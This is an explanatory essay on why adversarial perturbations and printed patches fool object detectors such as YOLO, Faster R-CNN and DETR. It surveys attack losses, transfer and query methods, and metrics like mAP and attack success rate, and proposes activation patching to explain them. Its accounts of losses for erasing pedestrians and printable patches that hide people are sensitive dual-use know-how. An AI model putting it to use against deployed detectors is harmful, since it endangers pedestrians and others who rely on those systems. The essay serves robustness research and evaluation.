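# Why adversarial attacks on object detectors work, and what success rates leave unexplained

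## Detectors, attacks on them, and what would count as an explanation

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Cars, robots and surveillance systems use detectors to find people, vehicles and road signs. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image, chosen to make the model err without changing the correct answer. For example, a pedestrian is still standing at the kerb, but the detector returns no box around her. Researchers have attacked detectors in this way since at least 2017, and the attacks often succeed, but it is much less clear why. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) introduce their own attack and write of existing ones that "it is rarely clear why they work". They argue that most published attacks show that a detector is vulnerable but don't explain why a particular change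 to the image caused the error.

At first it was not obvious that attacks on detectors were possible. Earlier work had fooled image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A detector has to find its own boxes, and it pools or resizes features along the way, which might break up a delicate pattern. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported some evidence for this worry in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. The detector Faster R-CNN still recognized stop signs that another group had altered to mislead a classifier, which received them already cropped. Lu and colleagues then built perturbations that did fool Faster R-CNN. In one photograph, small changes spread over the whole image made the detector miss a stop sign, while small changes to the sign alone made it label the sign a vase. Larger perturbations, designed to survive changes of viewpoint, also fooled a different detector,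 YOLO 9000, without adjustment. The experiment does not explain why one perturbation results in no box and the other in a vase. Posing that question properly requires knowing how a detector gets from pixels to boxes.

### From pixels to boxes

Consider a street photograph, 640 pixels on each side, in which a woman stands at the kerb. She takes up a region about 60 pixels wide and 160 high. (The woman and her scores are invented for illustration.)

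The first part of the detector is the backbone, a stack of layers that turns the image into feature maps. A feature map is a coarse grid over the image. Each cell holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which depend on the pixels in and around that cell. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), there is typically one cell for every 32 by 32 pixels, with 2,048 numbers in each. For the street photograph, the grid is 20 by 20, and the woman covers about two cells across and five down.

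A single grid that coarse makes small objects hard to find, and Carion and colleagues' detector did worse on them than its main rival. Many detectors therefore also keep finer maps from earlier in the backbone. The detector in *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2023) uses the outputs of the last three backbone stages. Another block of layers, which YOLO papers call the neck, then mixes the maps so that each scale carries information from the others.

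The detection head then computes candidate boxes from the mixed maps, producing far more candidates than there are objects. YOLO26, a recent member of the widely used YOLO family, has a dense head that outputs 8,400 candidates per image (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Ultralytics YOLO26*). That is the total number of cells in three square grids with sides of 80, 40 and 20 cells. Each candidate consists of four numbers for the box's position and size, plus a score for every class.

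Many designs add an objectness score, an estimate that the box contains any object at all. In the first YOLO, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, introduced, the final score for a class is a product:

score(person) = Pr(person | object) × Pr(object) × IoU

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Here it stands for how well the predicted box should fit the true one. Because the score is a product, lowering any factor lowers it, so an attack can remove the woman's box without making her resemble anything else.

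Dozens of neighbouring candidates may land on the same woman, and the detector reduces them to one in two steps, described by Zhao and colleagues. It first drops every candidate whose score is below a confidence threshold. It then applies non-maximum suppression (NMS). Within each class, NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, removes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a second threshold, and repeats the procedure on the remaining boxes. For example, two boxes of 60 by 160 pixels, one shifted ten pixels sideways from the other, share 8,000 of the 11,200 pixels they cover together, so their IoU is 0.71. If the second threshold is 0.7, NMS removes the lower-scoring box. In the clean photograph, the woman's best candidate has a confidence score of 0.71 and is the one that remains.

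Both steps are hard cut-offs. If the confidence threshold is 0.25, a drop from 0.26 to 0.24 removes a box, although almost nothing has changed inside the network. Researchers choose the threshold. Zhao and colleagues got the best benchmark accuracy from one YOLO model with a threshold of 0.001, which keeps even very doubtful boxes. Lu and colleagues raised the threshold of their face detector from 0.6 to 0.8 because it reported faces too readily. The same perturbation can therefore "erase" a face at one threshold but not at another.

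### Three families of detector

The pipeline above belongs to a one-stage detector, which computes boxes and classes in a single pass. The original YOLO, a small example, divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicted two boxes per cell, 98 in all. The cell containing an object's centre was responsible for detecting it.

A two-stage detector first proposes regions and then classifies them. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), the first stage places nine reference boxes, called anchors, at each position of the feature map, or about 20,000 for a typical image of 1,000 by 600 pixels. It gives each anchor an objectness score and adjusts its edges, and NMS then cuts the proposals to about 2,000. At test time, the top 300 go to a second network, which assigns each a class and refines its box. The detector can therefore miss a pedestrian either because no proposal covers her or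 because the second network classifies a good proposal as background.

Transformer detectors do without anchors and NMS. DETR, by Carion and colleagues, starts from a fixed number of learned vectors called object queries. Each query gathers information from the whole image through attention, a mechanism that lets every position exchange information with every other, and produces either one box or the label "no object". During training, a matching algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one query. A second box on the same object counts as an error, so the network has to learn to avoid duplicates. RT-DETR, a faster variant by Zhao and colleagues, selects its starting queries from the image features instead and saves time by restricting attention in its encoder to the coarsest feature map.

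The boundaries between the families have blurred. YOLO26 is a one-stage detector, but its default head outputs at most 300 boxes and needs no NMS. Its optional dense head, which produces 8,400 candidates and does need NMS, is usually slightly more accurate. Both heads share the same backbone and neck, so comparing them is a convenient way to study the role of NMS. If an attack removes a pedestrian only when the dense head is in use, NMS may be the reason, though the two heads also have different weights.

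The designs also differ in which pixels can affect a given box. The receptive field of an internal feature is the region of the image that can influence it. In the larger of the two networks that Ren and colleagues tried, a feature in the proposal stage has a receptive field 228 pixels across, on images scaled to 600 pixels on the shorter side. In the original YOLO and in DETR, every box depends on features from the entire image. In all three designs, pixels outside the woman's box can affect its score.

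### What the attacker changes, knows and wants

*A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes the perturbed image as x′ = x + δ, where x is the clean image and δ the perturbation. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises an adversarial loss, which falls as the detector's output gets closer to the error the attacker wants. Usually, some measure of the distance between x and x′ must also stay below a limit ε, called the budget.

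Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the distance used to measure them. L0 counts the values that changed, L2 is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Suppose one attacker shifts all 1.2 million colour values in the street photograph by 2 levels out of 255, and another shifts the values in one square of 64 by 64 pixels by 20 levels. The two perturbations have the same L2 size, but the first is a hundred times larger by L0 and the second is ten times larger by L∞.

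None of these numbers is a good measure of what a person would notice. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is meant to be a better one. It passes both images through a separate pretrained network and measures how far apart their activations are. Ranking attacks by LPIPS can reverse the order given by the number of values changed. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues ran existing attacks that add a false box to YOLO's output, one that altered nearly 99% of the values had an average LPIPS of 0.029, and one that altered only 0.5% had 0.223, where higher means more visibly different. They also divide their norms by the size of the image, which not everyone does, so budgets from different papers need checking before anyone compares them.

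An adversarial patch changes only one region of the image, typically a rectangle. Attackers often set no limit on how much the pixels inside may change, so the patch can be plainly visible, and someone can print it and stick it on a sign or a shirt.

A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. The gradient shows how to change each pixel to lower the loss fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker either uses only the model's outputs or develops the attack on a substitute model, hoping it will also work on the target. Some attackers who rely on outputs get only boxes and labels. Others also get confidence scores, which are far more informative because they show whether a failed attempt was moving in the right direction. Nguyen and colleagues add a grey-box category for attackers who know part of the system, such as its architecture but not its weights.

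An attack transfers when a perturbation made on one model succeeds against another. The second model may differ in input resolution, training data, backbone or the whole detection algorithm. Nguyen and colleagues note that transfer to a different algorithm can be hard, since models with different training may rely on different features. If that is right, successful transfer suggests that two detectors share something, though it does not identify what.

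An attacker can try to remove a detection, relabel it or add one that corresponds to nothing in the scene. Removing a detection means lowering its objectness or class scores, relabelling it means making a wrong class score higher than the right one, and adding a false one means raising the score of a candidate that should stay below the threshold. Less common goals include slowing the detector by flooding NMS with boxes.

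### Four things "why did it work?" can mean

Suppose an attacker changes each colour value in the street photograph by at most 2 levels, and the woman's box vanishes. Her best candidate's score falls from 0.71 to 0.19. Someone who asks why could mean four different things.

Someone asking why an attack worked may want to know which pixels mattered. Even if the attacker changed the whole image, most of the changes may have had no effect. Undoing them region by region might show that restoring a strip of pavement under a woman's feet brings back her detection box, while restoring her face and coat does not. Navaratnarajah and colleagues offer this kind of explanation with BlackCAtt, an attack that finds a small set of pixels sufficient for the detection and alters only those. They describe the resulting attacks as fully explainable because if the cause of a detection changes, the detection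 may change with it. This is a reasonable answer about pixels, but BlackCAtt treats the detector as a black box by design, so it doesn't explain why a woman's score should depend on a strip of pavement.

Or the question may be about which internal steps changed. A box can go missing in several ways. Objectness may have collapsed. The person score may have fallen while the "parking meter" score rose but stayed below the threshold. In Faster R-CNN, the first stage may have failed to propose the region. Or the woman's box may have shifted sideways until it overlapped the box of a man next to her, and NMS deleted it as a duplicate even though its score had hardly changed. The final score of 0.19 rules out this last possibility for the dense one-stage case, so outputs provide some evidence. But they don't identify the layer where the clean and perturbed runs diverge, or the activations that carry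 the difference forward.

Nguyen and colleagues sort published attacks by the component they target, and most target the class confidence score. This classification records what the attacker's loss is designed to change. If the loss rewards a lower person score and the person score falls, the attack has done what its designer intended, but that does not explain how a change of 2 levels in the pixels grew into a 0.52 drop in the score.

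A third reading is about why training left this weakness in the network. Perhaps nearly every pedestrian in the training images stood on pavement, so pavement became useful evidence for "person". Or perhaps the cause is the architecture, or the statistics of high-dimensional inputs, and the weakness would appear with any training data. An answer of this kind can be right about detectors in general and still not identify what happened in this woman's case. Someone could also trace every step the network took on this photograph without knowing why training produced those steps.

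The last of the four questions is how often the attack works. Suppose the attacker repeats the procedure on 1,000 photographs of pedestrians, and the detector no longer finds 700 of the pedestrians. The success rate is 70%, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the detector but answers only this question. The rate would be the same whether the detector missed all 700 because of the pavement under their feet or for 700 unrelated reasons.

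### The standard for a mechanistic explanation

A mechanistic explanation answers the question about internal steps and must meet three requirements. It must identify the steps by which the perturbation changed the output. It must predict cases that were not used to find it. And when an experimenter changes those steps directly, leaving the pixels alone, the output must change as the explanation implies. None of the papers above sets such a test, so this standard is a stipulation, meant to separate explanations from plausible stories, which are easy to invent.

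One explanation for the vanished pedestrian might be that the perturbation suppresses a dozen channels in the middle feature map (a channel is one of the numbers that every cell of the map holds). These channels are normally active where legs meet the ground, and the head derives most of the person score from them. This explanation is specific enough to test. It predicts that perturbations from different attack methods will also erase pedestrians if they suppress the same channels. It also predicts that the perturbation will barely lower the score of a pedestrian whose legs are hidden behind a parked car, because those channels contributed nothing to that score.

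The intervention could be activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of the model into another. The experimenter runs the detector on the clean photograph, stores the values of the dozen channels, and writes them into the run on the perturbed photograph. If the explanation is right, the woman's box comes back. Writing the perturbed values into the clean run should make it vanish. Patching a dozen other channels, picked at random, should do neither. That control matters because a perturbation shifts many activations at once, and a large shift can have no effect on the output.

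This test is trivial to pass if the experimenter copies over all the maps that feed the head. The head then receives exactly the inputs it had on the clean photograph, so the box has to reappear no matter what the true mechanism is. The evidence gets stronger as the copied set gets smaller.

A failed patching experiment can also be hard to interpret. Navaratnarajah and colleagues point out that, for image classifiers, an image often contains several separate sets of pixels that are each enough to produce the label, and they suspect that something similar explains why their own attack on detectors sometimes fails. Channels may be redundant in the same way. If either of two groups of channels is enough for the detector to find the woman, the perturbation must have damaged both, and copying the perturbed values of only one group into the clean run will leave her box in place. The explanation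 would then be incomplete rather than false, and the experimenter would have to find the second group and patch both together.

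## How loss-based attacks find a perturbation

An attacker can erase the woman's box without knowing which channels produced it. Most published attacks use optimisation, in which the attacker defines a loss over the detector's outputs and changes the pixels to reduce it.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss on fixed images. A loss-based attack works in much the same way, except that the attacker adjusts the image and keeps the weights fixed. Both use backpropagation, which works back from the loss through the network, layer by layer, to find how fast the loss would change with each number along the way. For the street photograph, one backward pass gives a gradient of 1.2 million numbers, one for each colour value.

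A common procedure, projected gradient descent, repeats a single update:

δ ← Π[δ − α · sign(∇L(x + δ))]

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only its direction, up or down, for each colour value. α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value that exceeds the budget back to the limit. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget of 8 levels out of 255, steps of 2 levels and ten iterations. A colour value of 120 can then end up anywhere between 112 and 128. If δ starts at zero and the gradient at that value keeps the same sign, the value reaches its limit after four steps and stays there.

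The sign function moves every value by a full step, even where its gradient is tiny, and tiny effects add up over a whole image. Suppose changing any colour value by one level changes the loss by one millionth. If the network responded linearly, moving all 1.2 million values by 2 levels, each in the direction that lowers the loss, would lower it by about 2.5. Moving them by 2 levels in random directions would typically change the loss by only about 0.002, because most of the effects would cancel.

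Experiments show a similar contrast between random noise and optimised perturbations. Researchers usually measure the damage in mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score for detectors, which falls when they miss objects or report false ones. On COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, the transformer detector DETR scores 42.1 out of 100. In Jayasundara and colleagues' experiments, random noise within the 8-level budget lowered that score to 39.9, and an optimised perturbation of the same maximum size lowered it to 0.97.

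### The terms of the loss

An attacker can build the loss out of the one that trained the detector. For a single candidate box, Nguyen and colleagues write the training loss as a weighted sum of three terms:

L_class = −Σ s_c · log ŝ_c

L_object = −p · log p̂ − (1 − p) · log(1 − p̂)

L_box = (b_x − b̂_x)² + (b_y − b̂_y)² + (b_h − b̂_h)² + (b_w − b̂_w)²

Symbols with a hat are the detector's outputs, and symbols without one are the answers it should give. The class target s_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, p is 1 if the box contains an object, and the four b values are the box's position, height and width.

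An attacker who only wants the detector to be wrong can keep the true answers and maximise this sum. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces the true class with the desired one and minimises the sum. To erase the woman, the attacker can set p to 0 for every candidate that covers her, which turns the objectness term into −log(1 − p̂). This term is 2.30 when a candidate's objectness is 0.9 and 0.11 when it is 0.1, so lowering the loss means lowering the objectness. For detectors without a separate objectness score, attackers lower the class scores or raise the "background" score instead.

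The loss terms can also conflict. Brightening a pixel might lower the person score but make the box fit better, so the weights on the terms affect whether the attack brightens or darkens that pixel.

### Why the loss has to cover many candidates

Suppose a man stands near the woman, and two candidate boxes cover him. Box A scores 0.9 and box B scores 0.8. They overlap enough for NMS to treat them as duplicates, so on the clean photograph NMS keeps A and deletes B.

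Now suppose an attacker minimizes a loss that contains only A's score and lowers that score to 0.1. The detector discards A because its score is now below the confidence threshold of 0.25. But NMS removed B from the clean output only because A scored higher. With A gone, NMS keeps B, so the detector still reports a man, with a score of 0.8 and a slightly different box, even though the attack brought its loss close to the minimum.

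The gradient doesn't reflect this if the loss is calculated from the final list of boxes, because NMS has already deleted B and no gradient passes through it. The attacker has to calculate the loss from all the candidates that existed before NMS. With the erasing loss from above, A and B contribute 2.30 and 1.61, or 3.91 together. Once A's score falls to 0.1, the total is 1.71, nearly all of it from B, so the next steps mostly lower B.

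The example is an extreme case, since A and B depend on many of the same pixels and a perturbation that lowers one will usually lower the other too. But the attacker still needs to know which candidates exist, and that depends on the detector. YOLO26's dense head has 8,400 candidates in a fixed layout. Faster R-CNN's classification stage receives a few hundred proposals, which change when the image changes. DETR has a fixed set of queries and no NMS. These differences are one reason researchers have often written a loss for a single architecture.

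### From dense proposals to printed patches

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that a perturbation could make Faster R-CNN misclassify all the original proposals, but the perturbed image produced new proposals that the detector might classify correctly. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), therefore covers many more proposals than the detector would normally keep. They raised the NMS threshold in the proposal stage from 0.7 to 0.9, which increased the number of proposals from about 300 per image to about 3,000. Most plausible boxes were then only pixels away from one that the loss covered, and the attack became stronger as the proposals became denser.

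DAG gives each proposal a wrong class, chosen at random, and minimises

L = Σ [f_correct(x + δ) − f_wrong(x + δ)]

where f is the raw class score and the sum runs over the proposals. Only proposals that the detector still classifies correctly contribute to the next step. On PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes, DAG lowered the mAP of one Faster R-CNN from 69.1 to 5.9. The researchers then shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which changes its arrangement but not its size. With the shuffled perturbations, the mAP was 68.7. The effect came almost entirely from the spatial pattern.

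In *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) attacked the proposal stage. One part of their loss lowers the objectness of every proposal that overlaps a real object and scores above 0.4. Another part pushes the predicted corrections to each box towards a very large value, so that any remaining proposal has the wrong shape. The attack reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone from 59.2 to 5.1 on 3,000 COCO images.

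Li and colleagues expected the attack to generalise because many detectors share the design of the proposal stage. Their results support this only modestly. Perturbations that nearly disabled the VGG-16 version lowered the score of a version with a ResNet-50 backbone from 59.5 to 47.9. Perturbations made on a MobileNet version hardly affected the VGG-16 version, which still scored 56.8. Adding together perturbations from five networks had a larger effect, lowering the score of an unseen detector, R-FCN, from 60.1 to 47.0. Transfer is probably limited because the optimisation fits the perturbation to the weights of the networks it is made on, and detectors with the same design still have different weights.

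In *TOG* (2020), short for Targeted adversarial Objectness Gradient, Chow, Liu and colleagues used such attacks on the fast one-stage detectors YOLO and SSD. Different versions make objects vanish, fabricate objects or change their labels. They also built a universal perturbation, which the attacker computes once and can then add to any image. Their follow-up, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), presents all of these as one procedure. The attacker specifies the detections the model should output and follows the gradient towards them, so an empty list gives a vanishing attack.

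In a patch attack, the attacker applies the gradient only to the pixels inside the patch. DPatch, for example, trains a patch on class scores and box shapes, and the patch need not lie on an object. Training is slow, and the original paper used between 1,000 and 20,000 iterations. When Nguyen and colleagues stopped after ten, Faster R-CNN's mAP had fallen only from 58.1 to 54.4.

Thys and colleagues designed a patch for a person to hold in front of a camera. Their loss lowers the maximum objectness score over the candidates for a person. The attacker finds the maximum again at every step, which avoids the mistake with boxes A and B, because B enters the loss as soon as A's score drops below B's. The loss also has two terms that don't depend on the detector. One penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and the other penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera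 may not capture well.

### AFOG and NumbOD

Detectors based on transformers have no proposal stage, and most have no NMS, so older attacks had less to target. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) returned to a loss on only boxes and class labels, which every detector outputs. Their attack, AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient), treats the detector's predictions on the clean image as correct, so the attacker doesn't need labels. It then changes the image to move the detector's output away from those predictions.

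AFOG adds a second map, A, with one weight per pixel. The attacked image is x + A ⊙ P, where P is the perturbation and ⊙ multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel. AFOG updates P in signed gradient steps and A in proportion to its gradient, so the perturbation can grow where the loss is sensitive and shrink elsewhere. The "attention" in the name refers to A, not to the detector's attention layers. The total change must still stay within a budget of 8 levels.

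After ten iterations, DETR's mAP fell from 42.1 to 4.1. A detector with a Swin-L backbone fell from 56.8 to 7.3, and one with the billion-parameter EVA backbone fell from 62.1 to 12.2. Two of the twelve transformer detectors held up better. AlignDETR fell from 51.4 to 18.1, and DETA fell from 62.9 to 25.6. But neither was robust in general, since a vanishing version of AFOG, which targets an empty list of detections, reduced their mAP to 1.6 and 3.7.

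The learned map seems to account for a fairly small part of this. Yahn and colleagues repeated the attack without the map and found that the map improved the result by 15.1% on average. If that average applies to DETR, the plain attack would have lowered its mAP to about 4.8 instead of 4.1. Their reported 82.7% improvement over the next strongest attack on Swin-L is also less impressive than it looks, because that attack was a transfer attack, made on a different model, while AFOG used the gradients of the detector under attack. On the convolutional detector YOLOv3, where TOG and AFOG both had the gradients, TOG did slightly better.

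Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) also designed *NumbOD* to avoid depending on particular modules. They point out that Li and colleagues' attack has no target in a one-stage detector, and that TOG can't attack Sparse R-CNN, which lacks both the standard proposal stage and anchors. NumbOD uses only the detector's final outputs. It selects the boxes that best fit each object and pulls their corners towards the top-left corner of the image, so that the boxes shift and shrink. It also lowers the score of the correct class and raises the background score. The last two loss terms encourage changes in fine texture and discourage changes in broad shapes.

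With the same 8-level budget, NumbOD reduced Faster R-CNN's score on COCO from 51.0 to 0.4. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Deformable DETR's score fell from 60.8 to 1.7. VFNet, the most resistant of the nine detectors on COCO, fell from 51.3 to 5.5.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives little support to the idea that their attack works by damaging fine texture, though they say that targeting it makes the attack more efficient. The full attack reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN to 0.38. Without the texture term, the mAP was 0.39, and without the box term it was 0.41. Only removing the class term made much difference, with an mAP of 8.67, and even then the remaining terms erased most of the detector's accuracy. With scores this close to zero, the experiment can't show how much each term contributes.

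Results from different papers are also hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues report that TOG lowered Faster R-CNN to 8.9 on COCO. Nguyen and colleagues allowed a slightly larger perturbation but only ten iterations, rewrote the code for another software framework, and got 25.8.

Other attacks target the attention layers that distinguish transformers. In *Give Me Your Attention* (2022), Lovisotto and colleagues trained patches to draw the attention of all queries to a single position that the attacker controls. This doesn't carry over to deformable attention, a variant that needs less computation because each query reads only a few sampled positions, since the queries have no position in common. The change in how this one layer works therefore required a new attack. In *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (2025), Alam et al. used two patches, one to redirect the sampling and another to hold the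 adversarial pattern, and reported an average precision of zero on COCO.

### Counting attacks by access and component

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues tabulates 23 attacks on detectors by the access they need and the component they target. The table allows a rough check of whether such attacks are generally white-box, specific to one architecture and based on a loss, as the designs above might suggest.

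Sixteen of the 23 attacks can use the target's weights and gradients, and the survey lists the other seven as black-box only. Two of the seven are hard to classify. Li and colleagues' attack uses the gradients of proposal networks and works far better on the detectors those networks came from. EBAD optimises its perturbation on a group of substitute models, but Yahn and colleagues classify it as white-box because it also needs the target's loss. Depending on how one counts these two, between 16 and 18 of the attacks are white-box. The survey also lists five of the 16 as usable in black-box settings, because their perturbations transfer.

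It is harder to judge how specific the attacks are to particular detectors. Twenty of the 23 attacks act on class scores, which every detector has, while five act on region proposals or NMS, which only some detectors have. The survey associates 10 attacks with a single type of detector and 13 with two or more. Many of the methods are therefore fairly general, and AFOG and NumbOD are more general still. However, someone who wants to attack a new detector with AFOG can reuse only the loss and has to recompute every perturbation from that detector's gradients.

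Almost all of the attacks involve a loss of some kind, even when the attacker can't see the target's gradients.

### Transfer attacks and query attacks

Transfer attacks take their gradients from substitute models. With several substitutes, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of their losses, hoping that a perturbation that fools them all will also fool an unseen model. Substitutes that resemble the target tend to work best. Perturbations that Xie and colleagues made on one Faster R-CNN lowered the mAP of another, with the same architecture but more training data, from 61.1 to 22.2. On a Faster R-CNN with a different backbone, the mAP fell only from 69.1 to 66.0.

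Nguyen and colleagues tested EBAD on 49 pairs of substitute and target, using 500 COCO images. A small version of YOLOv3 lost 43% of its mAP when the attacker used its own gradients, and 4.4% on average when the perturbations came from six other detectors. Some perturbations transferred better. Those made on Faster R-CNN, for example, reduced RetinaNet's mAP by 19%, slightly more than the 17% reduction for Faster R-CNN itself. Those two detectors have the same type of backbone, which may help transfer but clearly isn't enough, because DETR and a detector called FCOS also have it, and neither lost as much as 10% of its mAP to any other detector's perturbations.

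A query attack uses only the target's outputs. Estimating the gradient by changing one colour value at a time and watching the score would take 1.2 million queries per step for the street photograph, so query attacks change groups of pixels and keep the changes that help. Square Attack, developed for image classifiers, picks a random square, shifts its colours to the edge of the budget, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Sparse-RS, also developed for classifiers, limits the number of altered pixels instead. It repeatedly swaps some pixels in a small set for others and keeps the swaps that lower the loss. Parallel Rectangle Flip applies random search to detectors. It changes several rectangles on the objects at once and tries to reduce the IoU between the predicted and true boxes. BlackCAtt, by Navaratnarajah and colleagues, restricts the search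 to pixels that are sufficient for the detection.

These methods do without gradients, but most of them still need a loss to show whether the last change helped. At least one, Parallel Rectangle Flip, also requires the attacker to know the detector's architecture, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The main drawback is the number of queries. Several black-box attacks in the survey allow between 5,000 and 100,000 per image. In Yahn and colleagues' comparison, GARSDC reduced DETR's mAP to 6.0 without using its gradients, but took more than 3,000 iterations. AFOG, which uses the gradients, reduced it to 4.1 in ten. In this comparison, access to the gradients improved speed more than it increased the damage.

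### Whether a gradient explains the error

Someone who builds these attacks might argue that a white-box attack already comes with an explanation. For every pixel that changed, the attacker can point to a gradient showing that the change would lower the loss.

The gradient gives the exact rate at which the loss responds to each pixel at the current image. But this rate holds only for very small changes, and the attack soon moves beyond them. If the first gradient were a good guide to the whole perturbation, one large step would do nearly as much damage as ten small ones. Nguyen and colleagues ran the TOG attack on Faster R-CNN with one step and with ten. In the untargeted version, one step lowered the mAP from 58.1 to 48.3, while ten steps lowered it to 25.8 with only slightly more distortion of the image. The gap was smaller in the vanishing version, where one step lowered the mAP to 44.8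 and ten steps lowered it to 40.2. In the untargeted attack, at least, much of the damage came from directions that the attacker found only after the image had started to change.

The gradient also doesn't identify the computation behind the effect, because different mechanisms can give the same gradients at the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient at a pixel is a sum over every path through the network from that pixel to the loss. If the paths through one channel contribute −0.5, the paths through another contribute 0.3, and the rest contribute nothing, the pixel's gradient is −0.2. It would also be −0.2 if a single channel contributed −0.2 and the rest contributed nothing.

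A better version of the reply uses the gradients at every internal activation, which backpropagation calculates on its way to the pixels and attackers discard. An experimenter could keep them to see which channels the loss is most sensitive to, and this would be a sensible way to choose channels for a patching experiment. But these gradients are as local as the ones at the pixels, and the perturbation may not change a channel to which the loss is sensitive. The experimenter would still have to copy the clean values back in and see whether the woman's box returned.

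A gradient computed on one photograph doesn't show what will happen on another photograph or another detector. The supplement to *Adversarial Attention Perturbations* (Yahn et al., 2025) compares two versions of DETR that differ mainly in backbone depth. The paper's attack, AFOG, disrupted both, but it produced different false detections on the same five images. Universal perturbations are better evidence of a general weakness, because a single pattern works on many images. However, the attacker finds that pattern by lowering the loss over a whole training set, so its success shows that the images share a weakness without showing what the weakness is.

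Jayasundara and colleagues come closer to identifying an internal cause, because their loss contains no detector outputs. In DETR's encoder, each grid cell updates its features with an average of every cell's features, weighted by attention. For cells inside detected objects, the loss compares the raw scores that produce those attention weights with a corrupted target. In the simplest version, the target is zero everywhere. If the scores matched it, a cell on the woman's coat would give equal weight to cells on her coat, the pavement and the sky.

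With the zero target, the attack reduced DETR to 0.97, compared with 4.1 for AFOG with the same budget and number of iterations. The three other targets, which reversed the scores, shuffled them or moved the peak to the least relevant cell, each left DETR below 3. The advantage over AFOG was less consistent on other detectors. The zero-target attack was about level with AFOG on a ConvNeXt backbone (3.98 and 3.9) and close to it on EVA (11.6 and 12.2). From the results for all four targets, Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention structure itself.

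This doesn't yet show that corrupted attention makes the woman's box disappear. The attacker can change the attention weights only by changing the backbone's features, and the encoder averages those same features. The box could disappear because the encoder mixed the wrong cells, or because the features in all the cells were already damaged. The random-noise control can't distinguish these explanations, because random noise has little effect on either the weights or the features. An experimenter could test them by running the perturbed image with the attention weights from the clean one. If the box came back, the attack would work mainly through the attention weights. If it stayed missing, the damaged features would be enough to erase it. Jayasundara and colleagues report no such experiment, and leave to future work the reasons for the vulnerability and how corrupted attention affects the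 predictions.

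## What an attack success rate measures

After the attack on its attention weights, DETR's mAP was 0.97 out of 100, but it may still have detected some objects. A detector can score close to zero while still putting a box on many of the people in a scene, because duplicate, misplaced and spurious boxes also lower mAP. Attackers often report an attack success rate (ASR) as well, which sounds more direct but has problems of its own.

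### How mAP and ASR count errors

To compute mAP, an evaluator matches the detector's boxes to the true ones. A predicted box is a true positive (TP) if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Each true box can match only one prediction, so a duplicate is a false positive (FP), as is a box whose IoU is below the threshold. A true box with no match is a false negative (FN).

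precision P = TP / (TP + FP)

recall R = TP / (TP + FN)

The evaluator goes through the predicted boxes from the most confident to the least, and recalculates both numbers after each box. The average precision (AP) for a class is the area under the resulting curve:

AP = Σ (R_{i+1} − R_i) · P_{i+1}

mAP is the mean of AP over all classes, and often over several IoU thresholds too. Nguyen and colleagues express the damage from an attack as a percentage of the clean score:

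mAP drop = (1 − mAP_attacked / mAP_clean) × 100%

Suppose a detector finds all ten pedestrians in a set of photographs and reports nothing else, so its AP is 1. An attack then adds ten false boxes without changing the correct ones. If the false boxes all have lower scores than the correct ones, the AP stays at 1, because recall reaches 1 before the first false box is counted. If they all have higher scores, the AP falls to 0.33, even though every pedestrian still has a correct box.

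Real attacks usually cause several kinds of error at once. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) attacked a YOLO model that finds ships in radar images. Their patch lowered its mAP from 97.9 to 37.2. The share of ships it missed rose from 4% to 41%, and false alarms rose from about one in every 23 images to one per image. The mAP alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from missed ships and how much from false alarms. It can also rank attacks differently from the error counts. Of two older patches in the same test, DPatch lowered mAP slightly more than its variant RobustDPatch, but RobustDPatch caused more missed ships and almost three times as many false alarms. The test used only 100 images, so the small difference in mAP may be noise.

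ASR is simpler. For attacks that hide objects, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, define it as

ASR = 1 − TP / N

where N is the number of true boxes. False boxes don't affect it. Cao and colleagues treat the detector's output on the clean image as the truth, so a person whom the detector missed from the start can't count as a success. It also means that an unattacked detector has an mAP of 100 by definition, whereas DETR, for example, scores only 42.1 against COCO's own labels.

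### When half a pedestrian counts as none

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high. On the attacked image, the detector returns two boxes of 100 by 90 pixels, one over his head and chest and the other over his legs. Both lie entirely inside the true box, so each has an IoU of 9,000 / 20,000, or 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, neither box matches the pedestrian, so the evaluator records one missed pedestrian and two false boxes, and the attack counts as a success under ASR. At a threshold of 0.4, one box would match and the attack would count as a failure. The detector's output is the same in both cases, so a car that brakes for any person its detector reports would brake in both.

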